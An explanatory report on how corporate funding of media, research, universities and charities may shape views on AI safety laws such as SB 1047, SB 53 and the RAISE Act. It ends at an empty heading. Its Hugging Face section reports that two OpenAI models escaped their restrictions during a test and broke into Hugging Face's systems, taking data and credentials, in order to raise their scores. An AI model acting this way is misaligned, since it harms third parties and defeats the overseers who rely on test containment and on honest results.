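Recalls are a useful test because a manufacturer wants them kept quiet, while the people who drive its cars want to know about the danger. In a town with many Ford drivers, for example, Ford might advertise more, and the local paper would have more reason to report a Ford recall. If manufacturers were only advertising where their customers live, papers would therefore give big advertisers' recalls more coverage, so this can't explain why they gave them less. That makes the study better evidence of influence than the one on magazines, although it can't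 show whether anyone at the manufacturer complained or editors guessed what would annoy it.

### Who pays for research

The largest gaps between funded and unfunded authors come from research on health. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) analysed 106 reviews. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 per cent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 per cent). An author's ties predicted the conclusion even after Barnes and Bero allowed for the review's quality and whether it was peer reviewed.

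A gap that wide is a reason to distrust the industry's reviews, but it doesn't show whether the money changed what reviewers concluded. Tobacco companies may have looked for the few scientists who already doubted the danger, or they may have created some of the doubt by paying for it.

In drug research the gap is smaller but appears across many products and companies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the health research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 per cent more likely than other studies to find that its product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, did not explain the difference.

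A drug company can get a favourable result without falsifying data, by testing its drug against a weak dose of a rival's or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. There is also an innocent explanation for favourable results. A company that drops its weakest drugs early will sponsor trials of drugs that are more likely to work.

### How funding can tilt a field when nobody changes their mind

Suppose 100 scientists study a chemical. Half think it is dangerous and half think it is safe, and each publishes one paper a year. The manufacturer then funds ten of the scientists who think it is safe, so that they can study it full time, and each of them publishes four papers a year instead of one. Scientists who think the chemical is safe now publish 80 papers a year and the others publish 50, so half of the scientists write 62 per cent of the papers. Everyone is honest and nobody has changed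 their mind, but an official who counts papers will conclude that most experts think the chemical is safe.

The imbalance may grow because funded scientists can hire students, who learn their methods and then look for jobs. Funded scientists also have time to sit on committees and talk to journalists. A foundation that funded only scientists who feared the chemical would tilt the field just as effectively in the other direction.

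A leaked document from the oil company Mobil's charitable foundation shows this kind of selection, in which the company doesn't need recipients to change their views. The document, which Bertrand and colleagues reproduce in part, lists the grants the Mobil Foundation proposed for 1994, most of them with a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil". The foundation recommended $15,000 for a marine research station in Bermuda because one scientist's findings were "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities" and could lead to favourable regulation, and $12,500 for a Harvard centre that had influenced clean-air legislation and was likely to influence more.

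Funders can also choose the research question. Coca-Cola gave $1.5 million to a group that emphasised lack of exercise as a cause of obesity. Sound research on exercise can still help a soft-drinks company if it draws attention away from sugar. Coca-Cola did more than choose the topic, since emails show that one of its executives edited the group's mission statement.

Choosing who sits on an expert panel may matter as much. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, published a report estimating that about 100 million Americans had chronic pain. Two of the experts who compiled it led organisations that had reportedly received almost $1 million each from the opioid manufacturer Purdue Pharma. The figure spread widely, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration cited it in 2014 to defend approving a powerful opioid. By then a scientist behind the research had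 clarified that pain substantially impaired at most a quarter of adults. The National Academies, which had also taken $19 million from Purdue's owners, said those donations never paid for advice on pain or opioids. Even if that is true, people who run pain organisations are likely to see pain as a major problem, whoever funds them.

Bertrand and colleagues make a similar argument about comments on regulations. Officials learn something from a charity's decision to comment, because commenting takes time and money. If a company quietly covers that cost only for charities that agree with it, officials will overestimate how many people share the company's view, even though every comment is sincere.

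### How far the evidence carries over to AI

None of these studies is about AI safety law. Some findings in *Hall of Mirrors* suggest that the effect could be strong there, because co-commenting rose more in industries that a few companies dominate and on rules that attracted many comments. But weaker evidence suggests that grants had less effect on non-profits that focus on research or policy, as many groups in AI debates do.

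| Evidence | What the design can identify | Size of the effect | How far it transfers to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and colleagues on grants and comments | Whether a non-profit acts differently just after a grant. It can't rule out well-timed selection | Co-commenting up 46 to 76 per cent, wording closer by 3 to 6 per cent of a standard deviation | Well to charities that write to federal agencies, less well to state bills, which have no comparable national record of comments |
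| Bertrand and colleagues on grants and committee seats | Whether companies give for political reasons, but not whether recipients respond | About 6 per cent of corporate charity, or up to 16 per cent in other versions | Moderately, since AI companies also need particular legislators but may give without using a foundation |
| Beattie and colleagues on car recalls | Whether newspapers go easier on their regular advertisers when readers would want the news | Less coverage of regular advertisers' recalls | Well as a method, because AI incidents are also events that any newspaper can cover. Licence fees may work differently from advertising |
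| Warner and colleagues on cigarette advertising | An association, after adjusting for some differences between magazines | 38 per cent less likely to cover the risks at the average share of revenue | Weakly, though it suggests that a small share of income can matter |
| Barnes and Bero on passive smoking | An association between authors' ties and their conclusions | 94 per cent of reviews by authors with industry ties found no harm, against 13 per cent of others | Weakly, because the evidence on smoking was far more settled than the evidence on AI risk |
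| Lundh and colleagues on drug studies | An association across many products, which standard checks for bias don't explain | Favourable results 27 per cent more often, favourable conclusions 34 per cent more often | Best to safety tests of AI models that the developer pays for, and less well to opinions about legislation |

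## What do startups and developers that build on AI models want from safety law?

Startups became prominent opponents of AI safety regulation in 2024, when California's legislature debated SB 1047. Most of the bill's duties applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million training a single model, which left out almost every startup. Yet founders, their investors and several small-business groups campaigned against it until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Startups pay AI providers and get their money from customers and investors, so any pressure on what founders say is more likely to come from an investor than from an AI provider.

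### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it the following February. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models above the limits of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A company that stayed below these limits was not a "developer" under the bill.

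Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required yearly audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or about $10 million for a model just over the threshold.

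Two provisions of SB 1047 would have helped deployers. One would have voided any contract in which a developer shifted its liability for breaking the new law onto its customers. The other, in an earlier draft, would have required developers to sell access at published, uniform prices and barred unlawful discrimination between customers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). The final text has no pricing rule, and trade associations opposed the bill both with and without it.

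### Who signed the letters, and who backed the bill

Y Combinator, a startup incubator that takes a stake in the companies it trains, organised the best-known letter against the bill. More than 130 founders signed it (The Markup, *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill*, 2024). Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called it a "grassroots letter" that founders had produced in less than 48 hours (*‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, 2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published its own open letter and set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives.

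Both firms owned stakes in OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, and the bill would have covered OpenAI. The OpenAI stakes alone don't explain their opposition, because they also owned shares in many small companies. Neither firm hid its role, so the campaign doesn't fit the definition of a front group. But a founder may find it hard to refuse a request from an investor whose introductions and goodwill the company will need again.

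The letter is weak evidence of what most founders thought. More than 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised money since 2020, according to the venture capital association NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024). Even if every signer had founded a different one, they would have represented only about 3 per cent of these companies. A survey would be more useful if it drew founders at random from the customers of several AI providers and asked about specific clauses. Engine, a non-profit that lobbies for startups, has endorsed a bill in Congress to study the experience of AI startups.

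Some startups registered support for SB 1047, including Depict.ai, General Agents and Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. Two investment firms, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures, did too. Redwood Research and FAR AI, which research AI safety, also supported the bill. They might get more work or funding if such laws passed, so their support needs the same scrutiny as Y Combinator's opposition.

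AI providers were divided. Google opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and Meta expressed concerns. In August, Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks, while OpenAI opposed it.

Nineteen organisations had registered outright opposition by June. They included the National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply warning barriers for roadworks. Those suppliers have no obvious stake in frontier models. Their association probably joined because the California Chamber of Commerce was organising a coalition, and business groups often support each other in this way.

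### How the amendments answered the objections

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Senator Wiener complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill. He was particularly angry about Y Combinator's claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The draft made it perjury to lie in a safety certificate, but perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified.

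Legislators still removed the perjury clause, along with several other provisions that critics had attacked.

| Objection | Change to the bill |
|---|---|
| Developers could go to prison | Removed the penalty of perjury |
| Developers had to certify a model as safe before they could train and test it | Removed the certificate in June |
| Open-weight developers could not shut down copies on other people's computers | Limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controls |
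| Small companies that fine-tune models could become "developers" | Added a $10 million minimum for the cost of fine-tuning |
| Developers could not guarantee that a model was safe | Replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" |

These changes did not satisfy the business coalition. It wrote in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024), dated 23 August, that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. It also complained that cloud companies would have to predict whether a customer meant to "deploy" a covered model, but this complaint was out of date because the June amendments had replaced "deploy" with "train". More fundamentally, the coalition objected to a state regulating models at all, rather than harmful uses of them. That position is coherent, but it has little to do with company size.

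Critics who were more independent also still had objections. In a letter of 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's design. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. The Senate, which had approved an earlier version 32 to 1, gave final approval the next day.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He warned that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models and ignored smaller, specialised ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used for risky decisions. Startups had complained that the bill would affect too many smaller companies, and the governor's stated reason was close to the opposite. His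 message therefore gives little sign that he accepted the startups' argument, though it doesn't show how much their campaign influenced him privately.

### Did SB 53 quiet the small firms?

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. The bill has no ban on unreasonably risky releases, no shutdown requirement and no liability for the harm a model causes. Legislators weakened it further before passing it in September 2025. They raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

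In June 2024, 21 organisations were registered as opposing SB 1047, either outright or unless it was amended. Only nine registered those positions on SB 53, and the National Federation of Independent Business was not among them. The committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after the last amendments, so the true number opposing SB 53 may have been lower.

The exemption for small firms probably explains only part of this decline, because SB 1047 had also spared nearly all of them. The two bills differed much more in what they required of large developers. The response to New York's RAISE Act suggests that these requirements mattered. Startup groups campaigned hard against the act even though it too was aimed at the largest developers. As first passed, it barred unreasonably risky releases and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

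The associations' objections to SB 53 are hard to reconcile with their earlier warnings. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that the bill focused on large developers and argued that small ones could also build dangerous models. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and quoted the governor's experts in support. In 2024 the Chamber had said SB 1047 would devastate startups. A year later it wanted a law that would have put heavier duties on any startup with a sufficiently powerful model.

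The Chamber could reply that it had always wanted rules based on a model's abilities rather than its size or cost. But this position also suits its largest members, which would rather not face duties that small rivals are exempt from. A founder hoping to train a frontier model therefore can't count on a business association to defend an exemption for small companies.

### Are the main objections right?

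Opponents' argument about costs is strongest when it concerns startups' access to models rather than their own compliance. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that startups would lose the chance to build on "the latest, more capable AI models". This could have happened under SB 1047, because a nervous developer might have withheld a model or shut one down. The bill required developers to consider critical infrastructure before a shutdown, but not the ordinary businesses that relied on the model.

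SB 1047 did not require a licence, and it barred the release of a model only if it posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. SB 53 does not bar release at all, so businesses that build on AI models would face slightly higher prices at most. Opponents of the RAISE Act often wrote as if it applied directly to startups. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, which had nine signatories including Engine, cited New York's more than 2,000 AI startups but did not identify one that the bill would cover.

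The objection about open-weight models was stronger, and the Assembly's own analysts provided some of the best evidence for it. Under SB 1047 the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone else fine-tuned it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model. But far less training can change a model's behaviour. The committee cited OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text), could have an effect. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a range of fine-tuning.

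The final bill asked for reasonable care instead of a guarantee, and it covered only harms that the developer's own work had materially enabled. Its definition of a modified copy, read literally, even left out fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million, which was probably a drafting mistake. The bill didn't ban open-weight models, as Wiener said, but if a model could help someone make a biological weapon and a stranger could cheaply remove its safeguards, reasonable care might well have meant not publishing it. Startups that rely on free models would then have lost access that customers of a closed model would have kept. This objection barely applies to SB 53, which penalises developers only for breaking their own reporting and safety commitments.

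Conflicting state rules are a problem for AI startups. States also regulate products such as hiring software and chatbots, and the business that deploys a model often has duties of its own. Engine (2024) argued that startups find one national standard easier to follow than several state ones. But differences between state laws on frontier models, such as their deadlines for incident reports, hardly affect a startup that builds on someone else's model and has nothing to report. The conflicts are a reason to harmonise the laws that bind deployers, and groups that cite them against frontier laws are confusing two kinds of regulation.

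Engine also feared that the thresholds would not protect startups for long, because computing gets cheaper and regulators might lower the limits. SB 1047 guarded against this better than Engine acknowledged. The state could change the threshold for the number of operations by regulation, but only a new law could lower the $100 million threshold. If the price of computing halved, a model that had cost $100 million would cost $50 million, and the bill would no longer cover it. Engine's fear had some basis, though, because the committee said legislators might one day need to revisit the cost threshold.

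Falling computing prices affect SB 53 more, because it has no minimum training cost. Each year more companies will be able to afford enough computing to fall under its basic reporting duties. So far legislators have changed the limits in startups' favour by raising the revenue threshold and removing the attorney general's power to redefine who is covered. They have instead added duties for large developers, such as the audits in Illinois.

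### Who speaks for small firms?

Founders rarely have time to follow legislation, so most of what legislators hear about startups comes from organisations that claim to represent them. These organisations get their money in different ways.

Engine describes a community of thousands of startups, but its letter on SB 1047 did not name any members or funders. Engine gave more detailed reasons than most opponents and praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster that startups could use. After the August amendments, it joined seven other groups in asking for a veto. The groups complained in a letter, reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, that legislators had reduced the cluster to a feasibility study, one of the few objections about something startups would have received.

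The American Innovators Network is closer to its investors. It launched in April 2025 with Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and three companies, Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph, according to Axios' *Little tech launches new policy coalition* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz had invested in all three. By April 2026 the network listed 31 partners, most of them companies that make or use AI products. Because investors founded the network with their own companies as its first members, it can't provide independent evidence that startups agree with investors, though member companies may sincerely agree with its positions.

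*Stop the RAISE Act*, a page from the American Innovators Network's campaign against the bill, warned that early-stage startups "could be forced to shut down". The RAISE Act would not have covered a company at that stage, though some of the other bills the page attacked may have applied to startups. After Governor Kathy Hochul signed a softer version, the network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* welcomed changes that recognised "the unique needs of Little Tech", but the network still objected to the growing number of state laws. It had also asked senators to support a pause on state AI regulation, so further exemptions would probably not satisfy it.

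Another group charges its members, young AI companies, $1,750 to $3,500 a month ($21,000 to $42,000 a year) for "meaningful access to policymakers", according to Axios' *AI startups find a D.C. advocate in Obernolte* (2025). A company that pays this much presumably cares about the results, so its membership is better evidence of its founder's views than a free sign-up. But small startups can't easily afford it, and members may be paying for the introductions more than for the group's policies.

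Larger associations represent small firms alongside other members. The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include businesses of every size, wrote to Governor Newsom asking him to veto SB 1047. ACT, an app developers' association whose main sponsor in 2020 was Apple, also comments on AI law. In both cases, a legislator would learn more from the names of the small members that asked the association to take a position than from how many members it has.

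### Hugging Face as a hard case

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish open-weight models for anyone to download. It would lose business if liability discouraged them from publishing. In 2023 it joined GitHub, a site for sharing software, and other organisations in asking European legislators to ease the AI Act's burden on open-source developers. It also belongs to the AI Alliance, a group started by IBM and Meta that opposed SB 1047. This fits its commercial interests, though many people who sell nothing also favour open models.

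In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped their restrictions during a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for information that would raise their scores, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). They reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of changes to the public models on its site, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its models as the cause five days later.

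The attack gave Hugging Face a new reason to want strict rules on incident reporting, but neither Californian bill would have helped it much. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but it isn't clear whether the attack would fit. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Even if the attack had met that definition, OpenAI would have had to tell the attorney general but not Hugging Face. Businesses in this position would have an obvious reason to ask for a duty to warn victims.

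Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That could be a fair judgement about an accident or a polite remark about a company that publishes models on Hugging Face's site, but it is not a position on regulation. Hugging Face was still willing to publish details, releasing a 23-page report on the attack while OpenAI offered seven bullet points, according to Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

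The incident also strengthened Hugging Face's case for open models. While responding to the attack, the company used a Chinese model that ran on its own computers and that no American provider could switch off. The attack could therefore make it more supportive of reporting duties for developers like OpenAI but more opposed to limits on publishing model weights. Researchers would need to ask about the two policies separately, because a single question about support for "AI regulation" would not show the difference.

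Hugging Face's technical skill could also make it a candidate to evaluate other companies' models. But it hosts models from many developers, and its shareholders include Google and Amazon, so it would struggle to meet the Massachusetts proposal's independence test for Google's models. OpenAI could reasonably object that Hugging Face might be biased against it, because OpenAI's models recently attacked Hugging Face.

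## Do AI companies' gifts to universities and charities affect what these say about regulation?

In November 2025, the AI Alliance, whose members included several well-known universities, paid for advertisements against New York's RAISE Act while the bill was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. IBM and Meta launched the alliance in 2023 to promote open-weight models and other open AI research. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), an article for the technology site The Verge, put the cost of the advertisements at between $17,000 and $25,000. More than two million people may have seen them.

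The advertisements began on 23 November and warned that the RAISE Act would slow an industry "powering 400,000 high-tech jobs". The AI Alliance's *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses* gives that figure as the total number of high-tech jobs in the state, not as an estimate of how many were at risk. The campaign was small. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta had been concentrating their own New York lobbying money on bills like the RAISE Act. The Alliance could offer the good name of its academic members, which those companies' lobbyists couldn't.

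### Who spoke for the universities?

The Alliance had opposed the bill since June, when it wrote to the leaders of New York's legislature (AI Alliance, 2025). It called the bill's duties "unworkable" and predicted a "de facto ban" on releasing large open-weight models in the state. It described the letter's senders as representatives of a community that included "model providers, developers, academic experts, and nonprofits", but the only signatory was the AI Alliance Association, a trade association.

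The Alliance has two legal bodies. One, the AI Alliance Community, is a charity for research and education. Universities can join it for free, though it expects members to contribute time, staff or other resources. The other, the Association, does the lobbying, and companies pay between $1,250 and $75,000 a year to be members. Ten days after the letter, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that an IBM executive and a representative of Meta would co-chair both boards. ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, had a seat on the charity's board, but people from companies held every seat on the Association's board.

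So a trade association with no university on its board sent the letter. It is less clear which body ran the advertisements. Field attributes them to the Alliance as a whole, but the campaign's web page was written on behalf of the charity, which it described as more than 190 organisations that included "academic and non-profit institutions". A reader would reasonably have concluded that universities opposed the bill, though this wasn't necessarily improper, since US charities may do a limited amount of lobbying. The two bodies are also closely linked. According to the AI Alliance's *Leadership*, the same IBM executive chairs the charity's board and sits on the Association's, and one marketing lead works for both.

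There is no public evidence that any university approved the letter or the advertisements. Field asked nine of them, including New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth and Carnegie Mellon, whether they knew about the campaign. Eight did not reply, and Northeastern University sent no comment before publication. The AI Alliance didn't need their approval, because its two boards make general decisions and its published rules do not provide for a member vote on policy positions. In the Association, influence over policy now depends on dues. The top tier of members gets a seat on the policy steering committee, and the next tier votes for the committee. A company that pays $75,000 may also publish four opinion pieces a year and have anyone it likes write them; the dues scheme gives "academic" as an example.

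The universities knew they had joined a group with political aims. When the University of Notre Dame joined, it listed informing policymakers about "precision regulation for AI" among the Alliance's goals. But the universities may not have expected the Alliance to fight particular bills. The trade association did not exist yet in January 2024, when Dartmouth's provost said that the early work had gone into formalising partnerships between the members, according to The Dartmouth's *Administrators, professors discuss Dartmouth's entry into AI Alliance* (2024).

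By 2025 the member universities had more warning. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* had mentioned that member universities used open-source AI in their research. When the bill reached Governor Newsom, the Alliance issued another statement, whose second sentence began "As members of the AI Alliance". A university that disagreed, or had no view, could have asked the Alliance to stop using its name or published a sentence saying it took no position. Coles, the Australian supermarket chain, went much further when it forced the convenience stores' association out of the campaign against plain packaging.

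Some academics probably agreed with the Alliance. The Alliance acknowledged that the RAISE Act exempted universities' own research, but argued that companies might stop working with academics in New York or stop publishing open-weight models. Computer scientists who use those models had reason to worry about this whether or not anyone paid them.

Gifts from AI companies don't explain the campaign well. Field lists several ties between AI companies and the Alliance's academic members. Northeastern had a partnership with Anthropic, Dartmouth announced one in December 2025, and OpenAI paid for a journalism ethics initiative at New York University in 2023. But these ties are all with OpenAI or Anthropic, whereas IBM and Meta led the Alliance. The universities let IBM and Meta use their names by joining a free research network and then saying nothing.

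### What universities get from AI companies

AI companies support universities in several ways, each of which makes a different part of the university dependent on them. Free or discounted products affect the whole campus. Northeastern's deal gave 50,000 students and staff on 13 campuses access to Claude. Grants and computing credits matter most to individual laboratories. Anthropic, for example, has offered researchers on rare genetic diseases up to $50,000 in Claude credits over six months. Posts at AI companies tie individual professors to them, as with the Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board.

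Researchers who study the most capable models may have no good alternative to a company's help. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and computing worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Many academics therefore feel they have to work in industry to study such models. Students who hope for a job at an AI company may also be careful about what they publish, even if they have never had a grant from one.

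Suppose a university with an annual budget of $4 billion receives $5 million a year for four years from an AI company. The grant is about 0.1 per cent of the university's budget, so its president has little reason to worry about offending the company. But if the money goes to a research centre that spends $8 million a year, it pays for more than 60 per cent of the centre's work, and the director will have to dismiss people if it stops. A study of whether funding affects what academics say should therefore look at centres and individual professors rather than at universities' official statements, which seldom concern frontier models and would probably show no effect.

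Public money can reduce researchers' dependence on AI companies. In November 2026 New York opened a centre at Binghamton University to test powerful AI systems, and the centre will use computing power from a state programme, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). Its researchers will depend on the state budget, but legislators are less likely than AI companies to mind an unfavourable test result.

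### Anthropic's offer to the social sciences

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic promised an initial $200 million for research on how AI affects jobs and the economy. It published policy proposals at the same time, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that government should support people who lose out (Huamani, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published in July, the fund will mainly support projects that cost $5 million to $30 million, such as large randomised trials. The initial $200 million could pay for about 7 to 40 of these. Universities, research institutes and experienced non-profits may apply, but individuals may not.

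Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, criticised the offer in September in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (O'Connor, 2026), where she asked what harm the money would do to the "funding-starved" social sciences. In October, in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, she pointed to court documents about Meta's efforts to "control the scientific narrative on their products". Those documents are a reason to be wary of technology companies that fund research on themselves, but they concern Meta and don't show how Anthropic will run its fund.

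The political scientist Henry Farrell argued against relying on AI companies' money in a New York Times article with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. They argue that social science grew up in the nineteenth century to help the public understand what industrialisation was doing to people's lives, and that it should now do the same for AI. But the US government has cut its funding sharply, and many social scientists have left for AI companies that are in effect building their own social science programmes. In *How should social science think about AI?* (Farrell 2026), Farrell accepts that some people in these companies care about the public interest, but objects that the companies are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". He also suspects, without claiming he can show it, that senior staff know how unpopular AI is and want help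 making it acceptable.

Anthropic's agenda partly supports the main objection. Its five priorities are AI in the workplace, retraining, income support, giving workers a stake in AI's profits, and public investment. All five concern how to adapt to AI, and none covers whether society would do better with slower development or limits on what companies may release. Anthropic says it also welcomes ambitious proposals outside the list, but it is more likely to fund those that fit. Even if every study were honest, the literature could end up with a great deal on retraining and very little on slowing or limiting AI, much as the manufacturer in the earlier example skewed a field's research without changing anyone's mind.

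However, the agenda also covers taxes, which a company that wanted only flattering research would probably have left out. It invites researchers to compare taxes on company profits, capital gains and computing power, any of which Anthropic might have to pay. Amodei himself has suggested taxing "relevant companies" to finance a universal basic income.

There is a good case for accepting the money. A trial that guarantees people jobs, or gives them an income for several years, costs millions of dollars, and few other funders now seem willing to pay. If AI does put large numbers of people out of work, governments will need to know early which programmes help. It is also harder for a funder to influence the findings of a randomised trial than those of an essay or a literature review, provided the researchers publish their plan in advance and Anthropic can't block the results. On those terms,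 I expect the benefits to outweigh the risks for most individual projects.

The risk to the field as a whole is greater. Matias (2026) quotes the New York Times article's warning about "a world where there is no N.S.F. funding for social science". The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. If company money replaces public money rather than adding to it, researchers who want to ask unwelcome questions can't find support. Promises of independence in Anthropic's contracts wouldn't help them, because they would never have a contract.

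Anthropic has also given researchers access to policymakers. An earlier version of its programme offered grants and free use of its models, and Anthropic planned symposia with Georgetown University and the London School of Economics where researchers could present policy proposals to officials. A researcher who presents at such an event has an advantage over an equally good one who doesn't, even if Anthropic doesn't influence what either says.

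Company money could also make academics more worried about AI. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on a philosophy blog, points out that AI companies fund research on whether AI could destroy humanity, and suggests that this may benefit them by making the technology look "world-historically powerful". If so, the money might increase academic support for safety regulation. The suggestion is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that industry funding always makes scholars complacent.

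### Universities as customers

Universities also buy AI products, and have been willing to complain about them. In October 2026, British education providers urged AI companies to be more open about costs and governance, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities push for AI firms to be more transparent on costs* (2026). They wanted to avoid extra fees and unnecessary disruption as the technology changed.

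Their concern about prices makes sense because leaving a provider gets harder over time. Smith (2026) explains in *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don't Need AI Lock-In* that staff build their routines around one system, students learn with it, and the university connects it to its other software. Changing provider then means undoing all of that. UNSW Sydney, an Australian university, is giving more than 80,000 students and staff access to an OpenAI product, but it is also building a system that lets them use several companies' models. That should make it easier for UNSW to refuse a price rise, and perhaps to criticise OpenAI.

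In September 2026, education ministers meeting at UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science body, called for AI systems in education that outsiders can audit and for data that schools can move elsewhere. Kemmerling's theory would predict these demands from businesses that depend on a powerful supplier, because the demands limit the supplier's control over its customers. They have little to do with catastrophic risk, so a university could press hard for them and take no interest in whether a frontier developer publishes a safety plan.

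People at the same university can also hold different opinions. Some Dartmouth professors were uneasy about the arrival of AI companies on campus, according to New America's *Dartmouth College Went All-In on AI. Then Came the Tension* (2026), which summarises a Boston Globe report. Dartmouth belonged to the AI Alliance and had just become a partner of Anthropic. Professors were still free to object to these agreements, which administrators had signed.

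### Charities and unions

Charities usually have less protection from donor pressure than universities, because they have no tenured staff and many have only a few large donors. Some have kept criticising AI companies while working with them.

The clearest example is the American Federation of Teachers, which advised schools against chatbots in elementary classrooms although AI companies fund its teacher training. That advice could lose its funders customers, so it is better evidence of independence than a vague statement about responsible AI. But a union also has income from members' dues, and those members would notice if it stopped speaking up about their classrooms, so the case doesn't tell us much about what a small charity would do. The advice also concerns a product used in schools, and a union can speak out about that without taking a position on frontier models.

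In January 2026 Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, and OpenAI merged their rival proposals for a Californian ballot measure on children and AI. Common Sense Media publicly supported the states' right to make AI laws both before and after the merger. A month before it, the organisation's founder defended that right in *Comment on Executive Order* (Steyer, 2025) and attacked a presidential order against state AI laws as an attempt "to curry favor with industry". In September 2026 Common Sense Media signed the letter in which twenty organisations asked Senate leaders to protect the same right.

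Common Sense Media's position on state laws therefore seems to have survived the partnership. That is only one organisation and one issue, and a joint campaign is different from a grant. The partnership may have affected the measure, since each side presumably gave something up to reach a compromise. Common Sense Media knew it was working with an AI provider, but a smaller group that endorses such a measure later may not know that an AI provider helped to write it. The case of the Connected Commerce Council's supposed members shows that people sometimes know little about a campaign that uses their names.

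The influence of the largest gifts is harder to assess. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million for work on the economic effects of AI will presumably reach many organisations that have never had a view on frontier models. A job-training charity that takes a grant and says nothing about safety law would probably have said nothing anyway. Silence is stronger evidence of influence when an organisation used to comment on AI laws and stopped after the money arrived.

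AI companies' employees also donate, and they could influence charities without any instruction from their employer. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations), argues that Anthropic's staff share information, friends and a financial interest in the company. If they therefore favour similar charities, those charities will grow and others will shrink without anyone coordinating it. The post also gives the counterargument that Anthropic employs thousands of people who disagree with each other, and that drug company employees often donate to groups critical of the industry. It is not yet known whether the donations have this effect. Many charities that might receive them want stricter rules, so any influence could favour regulation as easily as oppose it.

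### Has anyone tested for an effect?

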